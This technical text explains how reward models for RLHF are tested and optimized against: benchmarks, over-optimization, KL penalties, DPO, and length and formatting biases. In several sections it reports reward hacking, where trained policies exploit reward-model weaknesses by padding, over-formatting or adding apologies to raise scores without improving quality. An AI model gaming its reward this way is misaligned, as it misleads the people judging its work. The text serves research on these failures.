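Held-out comparisons usually come from the same annotators, sources of prompts and language models as the training data. A stricter test is to hold out an entire topic or source of prompts. Developers who collect comparisons in batches, as Meta did, can also test the current reward model on each new batch before training on it.

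During training, the reward model has to distinguish between answers from one policy, which is often harder than with answers from different language models. Frick and colleagues tested this with questions whose answers a program can check. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the same language model, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The best reward model chose the correct answer in 69% of pairs on average, but in only 59% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A baseline that scores answers by length averaged 46%, and only 31% on programming questions.

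Disagreement among annotators does not limit the accuracy a reward model can reach on these tests, because each pair has a right answer. But the tests measure correctness, and annotators may miss mistakes or care about other qualities.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

When two answers differ in many ways, a reward model can choose the better one for the wrong reason. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

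Their public test applies this idea to 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. Most of the answers come from GPT-4o. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, the researchers used known solutions and automatic tests to identify the wrong answers. Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

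Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. In the "easy" ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. The difference in accuracy between the easy and hard comparisons comes from style, since the content is meant to be the same. The table shows the accuracy of four of the nearly 40 models the researchers tested.

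| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average, but when the wrong answer was more elaborate, it chose that answer more often than not. Its accuracy on these hard cases was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the right answer was plainer.

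Newer reward models do much better on this test. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Because the average weights the three levels equally, the model's accuracy on the hard level must be at least 78%. Part of the gain may come from developers tuning their models to the test, which has been public since 2024, but a reward model that still relied heavily on style could not reach that average.

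Developers can test other features the same way, for example by changing only the nationality of a person in the answer. The edit has to change nothing else. Adding an apology, for instance, also makes the answer longer, so a lower score could be due to the length.

### The main public benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) established the standard format for testing reward models, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer and the model must score the better one higher. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores on RewardBench are now close to the maximum, and its design favors reward models trained on preference data that GPT-4 generated.

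Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are people's requests to chatbots that no earlier benchmark had used. The six categories are factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In every category except ties, which tests equally good answers, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. Malik and colleagues labeled the answers in different ways. For example, a program checked whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding the letter "u", while two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate.

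Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because the new format is harder. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves. They take this as a possible sign that other developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% for staying on topic but only 66.3% for following precise instructions. A year later, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% for a system built on the language model Qwen3.5-27B, so the best average had barely risen.

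Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, tests reward models against human judgments as well as for correctness. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 language models. With ties excluded, the best reward model matched 66.6% of the votes, and a combination of several language models acting as judges matched 68.6%. Nobody knows how often two visitors would agree, so these figures may be close to the highest achievable agreement or well below it.

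Most new benchmarks in 2026 are specialized. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers legal questions and lists other benchmarks for following instructions, answering from retrieved documents, and carrying out tasks as an agent.

### Whether benchmark scores predict a better policy

Researchers test a benchmark by using many reward models to choose answers or train policies, then correlating the models' benchmark scores with the quality of the results. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which appears in the table, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training against a reward model.

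| Benchmark | Reward models | How the researchers used them | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Choosing the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| PPE, accuracy on human votes | 9 | Labeling pairs for DPO | 0.77 |
| RM-Bench | 4 | Training with PPO | 0.55 |
| Original RewardBench | 4 | Training with PPO | 0.21 |

The first result is the strongest. It covers many reward models with a wide range of scores. Choosing the best of 16 answers is also very similar to the benchmark's task of choosing the best of four, and the language model that writes the answers stays the same. In training, by contrast, the policy changes in response to the scores, so it can move towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly, a problem called over-optimization.

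Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link when they trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the Tulu 3 8B language model after supervised fine-tuning. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, or had been trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore barely improved the policy. The researchers advise developers to apply the method behind a successful reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

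Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test with people. They sampled answers to 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used each of nine reward models to pick preferred and rejected answers. They then trained the starting model with DPO on each set of choices, which gave nine policies, and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena visitors. The best policy scored 1216 on the site's scale and the starting model scored 1178, a gap that corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored between 1172 and 1176, so training on those reward models' choices brought no measurable benefit. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

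In this experiment, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Accuracy on human votes had a correlation of 0.77, but with nine reward models the plausible range is about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine policies, and the best of many noisy measures tends to look better than it is. When they combined results for different kinds of prompt, a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training, which seems plausible.

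Liu, Yao and colleagues call the link between RM-Bench and policy performance strong, but their evidence comes from only four reward models. They report a correlation of 0.55, with a 7% probability of one that strong arising by chance. That probability fits about a dozen data points, so they seem to have counted each model's results in mathematics, code and safety separately. But results from the same model are not independent. With four data points, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 45% of the time.

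Later work also finds that accuracy is a limited guide. *R-Align* (2026) compares reward models that write out their reasoning and finds a correlation of only 0.37 between their accuracy on one set of human preferences and the quality of the resulting policies. A measure that also checks their reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to detect. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose during training largely because answers got longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

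Two reward models with the same accuracy can also differ in how useful they are for training. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the policy's answers, the policy gets little indication of what to change, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Malik and colleagues cite earlier research showing that how much the scores vary affects the result of training.

### What reward models score highly

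A benchmark tests only the failures its designers thought of. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a more open-ended test. The researchers gave ten leading reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Models based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those based on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000.

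Two reward models from the same developer scored tokens quite differently. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top and slurs and words for violent crimes at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, and many of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to penalize the words themselves.

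Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and for some of the models this held even after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. Word frequency shouldn't matter to the question, so the effect may be left over from the original language model, which learned to predict common words.

In a separate test, the researchers compared the reward models' rankings of about 7,500 people, things and concepts with votes from a public website. A typical reward model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the voters, and two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. The gap between people and models is hard to interpret because the voters also saw pictures and were giving personal opinions. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first. Disagreement between models is more informative, since all of them ranked the same items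 in answer to the same question.

One-word answers are unlike most of the text that reward models score, so a low score for a word doesn't prove that the model penalizes full answers containing it. Scoring one-word answers is best for finding suspicious cases, which developers can then test with pairs of complete answers that differ only in the group they mention.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced one of these differences to the language models on which the reward models were built. Using word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the prompt, they found that Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities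 they gave those words before any fine-tuning. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

A reward model's scores reflect more than the annotators' judgments. The comparisons leave many aspects of the scores undetermined, and the language model used to initialize the reward model seems to determine some of them. Developers can check for this by training two reward models on the same comparisons, each starting from a different language model, and examining the answers on which their scores disagree.

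Some researchers try to describe in plain language what a reward model has learned. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest which feature made one answer score higher than another. It tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Training on the results of these tests improved the suggestions, but only 38% to 48% passed both tests, depending on the models. Developers should therefore test an explanation before relying on it, because even a convincing one is often wrong.

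Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct what a model infers about their preferences. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in a set of examples and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth in movies. The method links each dimension to a direction in the network's features. After making some choices, people see the model's inferences and can edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on movies, with about 450 people each, these edits could improve predictions of further choices.

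Answers from language models seem harder to describe this way. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among them, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. The difference may matter less than it appears, since much of the variation between two texts has nothing to do with which is better. But the experiments didn't test people's choices between such answers.

### When to stop

There seems to be no agreed pass mark for a reward model. Poor calibration alone is often repairable by rescaling the scores, but other results are good reasons not to train a policy on them:

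- Held-out accuracy is above the ceiling. If annotators agree on 73% of pairs and the reward model predicts 90% of single labels, test data has probably leaked into training.
- The reward model does no better than a crude rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.
- On fresh comparisons between the current policy's answers, accuracy is near or below 50% for an important kind of prompt, even if the average is good.
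- Better formatting regularly lifts a wrong answer above a right one, or changing only the group an answer mentions shifts its score substantially.
- In a short trial run, the policy's score rises but people who compare its answers with the starting model's, without knowing which is which, see no improvement.

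## Training the language model against the score

Developers can use a reward model's scores to choose among a language model's answers without changing the model, or to train the model to give high-scoring answers more often. DPO also trains the language model, but directly on the comparisons. All three methods favor answers with higher estimated utility, and can favor them too strongly.

### Choosing the best of n samples

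Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, does not change the language model. Suppose a language model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $n = 4$, the chance that at least one sample is C is $1 - 0.9^4$, so the user sees C 34% of the time instead of 10%, and with $n = 16$ this rises to 81%.

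The KL divergence measures how far this moves the distribution of answers. It is the average of $\ln(\text{new probability}/\text{old probability})$ over answers drawn from the new distribution. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ if no two samples get the same score, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Each doubling of $n$ adds less than 0.7 to the divergence but doubles the computation needed for every answer.

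### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters, so generating an answer takes no more computation than it did before training. In PPO, the standard algorithm, the language model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The algorithm then makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, and it limits how much the language model can change in one step.

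Many small steps can still add up to a large change. Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may then exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from each score:

$$r(x,y) - \tau \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (usually the model after supervised fine-tuning), and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 5, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the answer's score by about 0.5.

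The policy that maximizes the average penalized score has an exact formula. For one prompt, let $\rho_i$ be the reference probability of answer $i$, $\pi_i$ its probability under the policy, and $r_i$ its score. The average is

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i} = -\tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i e^{r_i/\tau}},$$

because $r_i$ is the same as $\tau \ln e^{r_i/\tau}$. Now define

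$$\pi^*_i = \frac{\rho_i e^{r_i/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \rho_j e^{r_j/\tau}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the $\pi^*_i$ add up to 1. Substituting them gives

$$\tau \ln Z - \tau \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\pi^*_i}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. Each answer's probability under $\pi^*$ is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\tau}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

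| | A (score 0) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy with a penalty of 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Policy with a penalty of 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Economists use the same formula to model human choice, and Zeng and colleagues call this model perturbed utility. Unlike a random utility model, it has no noise. People know the utilities but lose some utility when they move away from a default pattern of behavior, so they don't always choose the option with the highest utility.

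### How a moderate preference becomes near-certain behavior

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer C to B in 73% of comparisons. With a penalty of 0.25, the policy gives C 18 times as often as B, even though the reference model gave B three times as often as C. The formula explains why:

$$\text{policy's odds} = \text{reference odds} \times (\text{annotators' odds})^{1/\tau}.$$

A penalty of 0.25 raises the annotators' odds to the fourth power, and a penalty of 0.1 raises them to the tenth. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and annotators split 60–40 between them, the policy splits 60–40 with a penalty of 1, 84–16 with a penalty of 0.25, and 98–2 with a penalty of 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, even a 51–49 split would lead the policy to give the majority's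 answer every time.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the annotators disagree. If the 40% misread an answer, a policy that nearly always gives the better answer corrects their mistake. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that a language model shouldn't repeat a misconception in half of its answers just because half of people believe it. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want the policy to match people's preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer, such as a request to suggest a drink. If 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, a policy that suggests coffee 98% of the time fails to reflect how their preferences are split.

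Xiao and colleagues also identify a bias that remains even when the reward model is perfect and the penalty is 1. Annotators choosing the best of A, B and C would pick C 67% of the time, but the policy gives it only 34% of the time, because the reference model rarely produced it. The policy would match the annotators only if the reference model gave all the answers equally often. At this penalty, if the reference model gives one answer almost no probability compared with another, so does the policy, unless the score gap is very large. They call the extreme case, in which a minority's preference has virtually no effect on the policy, preference collapse.

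To see how common such imbalances are, they sampled pairs of answers and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is responsible, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If so, the result may exaggerate the problem, because a long and a short answer can express the same opinion, and the effect on a minority depends on the total probability of all wordings of its view.

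Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$, which rewards variety. They prove that the best policy then gives each answer a probability of $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$, which equals the share of annotators who would pick it under the Plackett–Luce model. But the bonus also favors nonsense, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model may not score them sensibly. Perplexity, one measure of fluency, is low when the model assigns high probability to its own text. For a small model, OPT-1.3B, it was about 7 with the KL penalty and 2,344 with the bonus.

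They therefore used the bonus only for answers to which the reference model gives more than a minimum probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama's perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and its answers became more than twice as long. The mismatch fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33, when they multiplied the reward model's scores by ten. The mismatch measures agreement with a reward model, so these results don't show whether the policy came closer to what people prefer.

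A policy that concentrates on a few answers is also harder to use for other purposes. Joshua Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that this kind of training improves welfare when the goal is stable and the score reflects it. When people's goals vary or change, building one fixed weighting into the model makes it less flexible. In the example, someone who wants answer A gets it in 60% of samples from the reference model, but in only about 0.2% from the policy with a penalty of 0.25.

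### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \ln Z(x).$$

For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. It therefore cancels, and the probability that the chosen answer $y_w$ beats the other answer $y_l$ is

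$$\sigma\!\left(\tau \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, except that an answer's score is now $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same substitution works for full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model.

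The example confirms the formula. With a penalty of 1, the policy's implied scores for A, B and C are $\ln(0.28/0.60) = -0.77$, $\ln(0.38/0.30) = 0.23$ and $\ln(0.34/0.10) = 1.23$. These are the original scores of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by 0.77.

At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implied score is 0 and every predicted win rate is 50%. With a penalty of 0.1, raising a prediction to 73% requires the odds between the two answers to change by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The change per token can be small, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each answer has 100 tokens, it is enough to make each of the winner's tokens about 5% more probable and each of the loser's about 5% less probable.

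DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it skips the reward model and generates no answers during training. It also gave better results when Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, and people comparing the two methods' summaries chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

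The evidence for dialogue is weaker. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO training, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well or better. None of their models had more than 6 billion parameters.

### Over-optimization

If developers keep training against a fixed reward model, the score usually keeps rising, but quality as judged by people rises only for a while and then often falls. This is called over-optimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

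Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. Following quality throughout training would have required a great many human judgments, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy with both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

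They described the gold score with two curves, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimization counteracts this gain. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

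Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, since with fewer the proxies did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data gave no better gold score than a single pass, but four times as much data raised the score substantially. Larger policies started with better answers and gained less, but they over-optimized by about the same amount.

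The KL penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other.

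### Why quality falls

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality on their own. Suppose each proxy score is the true utility plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then favors errors that raise the score as well as good answers. On average, true utility would rise by half as much as the score, but it would never fall.

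Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a consistent direction on answers unlike those it learned from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An occasional apology may do little harm, but a policy trained on those scores will add apologies where nobody wants them.

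*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimization in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in methods that only select among samples. It proposes a common explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in which strong optimization pushes the policy towards changes that the reward model can't detect but people can. For example, if a reward model scores correct and wrong dates the same, training against that score doesn't discourage the policy from getting dates wrong.

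Gao and colleagues' experiment probably understates the difficulty that would arise with real annotators. The gold model gave consistent labels and was a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so the proxies may have imitated it more easily than they would imitate people. The researchers also note that their design leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what they really want.

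### How far the data allow training to go

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true scores of the answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

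where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the developer has more data than the training uses. If the data term is smaller, moving further from the starting model adds risk without raising the limit. The researchers therefore advise letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The divergence under best-of-$n$ sampling grows with $\ln n$, so $n$ can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm (ignoring $p$) but raises the greatest possible gain by only about 41%.

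Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that each proxy could produce closely followed the square root of the logarithm. But for the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fit almost equally well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the experiment is stronger evidence of sharply diminishing returns than of the exact curve. They tested selection and reweighting of existing samples but didn't train a policy, and they used no human judgments.

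### Ensembles and fresh rankings

One remedy is to fit several reward models to the same comparisons and be cautious where they disagree, for example by using the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score a very apologetic answer 6, 1 and 2, and a plainer one 3, 2.5 and 2.5. The apologetic answer has the higher average, but using the lowest score favors the plainer one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this approach reduces overoptimization.

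*PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and reward models built on the same language model are likely to share some errors, given the inherited biases that Christian, Thompson and colleagues found. *PIRA* also lists averaging the parameters of several reward models and penalizing uncertain scores, but considers many of these methods too complex to use easily. It adds that simply keeping the policy close to its starting point often leaves some of the model's potential unused.

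A more direct remedy is to have annotators rank the current policy's answers and refit the reward model, as Meta and Anthropic did in regular batches. If the policy has started to apologize too much, annotators will now see those answers and can rank them lower. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the gold score increases by

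$$\beta d \ln k.$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to the total distance. The estimated benefit of each extra round shrinks quickly. Going from one round to three adds $1.1\,\beta d$, while a fourth round adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated collection of rankings in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimization decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, although it left less freedom to optimize. The logarithm predicts roughly this leveling off, so fresh rankings may still have been helping.

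*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model without waiting for new rankings, by giving it access to the policy's internal activations. In a small demonstration, these activations differed clearly between eight over-optimized answers and eight normal ones. This access could help a reward model detect that the policy has changed, but only new human judgments can show directly whether people like the change.

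### DPO or a separate reward model

DPO and the two-stage method both assume that human rankings follow the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model, and both aim for the same best policy under a KL penalty. With unlimited comparisons of every possible answer and perfect training, they would produce the same policy. They differ in how they treat answers that nobody has compared.

Suppose annotators have compared only A and B, and the penalty is 1. DPO fits the 73% preference for B perfectly if the policy gives B about 1.36 times as often as A. All three of these policies do:

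| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy if C's score is 2 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| C keeps its reference probability | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Most of the probability moves to C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

The DPO loss is the same for all of them. In the last policy, even the probability of the answer that annotators preferred has fallen from 0.30 to 0.06. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this kind of failure as likelihood displacement. A policy trained with reinforcement learning would soon produce C, and the reward model would then score it. If the score were low, training would make C less likely again. The KL penalty would also penalize the increase in C's probability.

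The two-stage method therefore depends on the reward model scoring C correctly by generalizing from other answers. DPO depends on the comparisons covering the answers the policy will later give. It also works best if the compared answers came from the reference model. When they came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch.

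DPO can also over-optimize. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, later work by Rafailov's group found the same rise and fall in quality, sometimes within one pass through the data. Rafailov and colleagues had suspected this in 2023, when they saw a slight decline late in one of their training runs.

Xiao and colleagues cite several later studies that, unlike the original paper, found DPO inferior to training with a reward model. One possible reason is that the policy's answers drift away from those in the fixed dataset. DPO seems the better choice when a developer has limited computing power and a good set of comparisons between answers like the policy's own. A separate reward model is more useful when the developer has many prompts without comparisons or expects the policy to change a lot. It also lets the developer run the checks on accuracy and style before training any policy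 on its scores.

Developers can combine the two approaches by sampling new answers from the current policy, having people or a reward model compare them, and running DPO again. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends such online or hybrid methods to address the limits of fixed data.

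## What rankings do to tone, style and content

Training on human judgments made language models much more useful. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion, apparently because InstructGPT did what they asked. InstructGPT had also learned from written demonstrations, so the rankings don't explain all of the improvement.

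The same training also picks up, and can amplify, slight preferences that annotators may not know they have. Suppose the longer of two answers wins 56% of comparisons, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. If the reward model learns this preference exactly, a policy trained with a KL penalty of 0.1 gives the longer answer 92% of the time.

Researchers have documented several such habits but have had less success tracing each one to the annotators, the reward model or the training of the policy.

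### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to open questions. Stack's preferences are inferred from upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, which is synthetic, a language model wrote both answers, and a hint in the prompt made one of them worse.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
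|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons that the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing the average score before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, scores within the groups hardly rose, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers rather than from better answers of the same length. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from lengthening them.

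The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models, not people, judged these comparisons, and they may favor longer answers.

Length alone doesn't explain those wins. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting WebGPT model gave even longer answers, but they won only 48% of the time. Training on length without a KL penalty also did worse, winning 53% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages padding and repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

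They trace the problem mainly to the reward model. The WebGPT annotators preferred longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. During fitting, the reward model kept giving nearly even odds on most comparisons. The ones it became confident about mostly fit the rule that longer is better, and when it was confidently wrong, the annotator had usually chosen the shorter answer. It seems to have learned little beyond length, the easiest pattern in the data.

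Changing the PPO stage helped only partly. Tripling the KL penalty held WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but they won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO answers. The researchers also balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this produced answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the scores still correlated with length.

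The results in *Nemotron-Cascade* suggest that larger reward models are less easily fooled by length.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is even easier to change than length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared the winning and losing answers in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Winning answers were 20% longer on average and more often had bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. In other datasets, GPT-4's choices usually showed the same preferences more strongly. They also showed a preference for emojis and links, which people's choices did not.

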